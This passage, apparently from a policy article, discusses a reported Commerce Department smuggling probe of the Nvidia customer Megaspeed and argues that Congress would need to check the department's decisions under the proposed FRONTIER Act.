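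Lau and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* report about Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer that Commerce Department agents had investigated for months over suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case moved to the Justice Department. A spokesman said the Commerce Department had followed proper procedure, and the order of events doesn't prove that Nvidia's lawyers caused the move. In November the Commerce Department placed Megaspeed under export restrictions, and congressional Democrats have promised to investigate the department's handling of chip exports. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would also decide whether a developer had to stop using its most valuable model, so Congress would need a way to check those decisions too.
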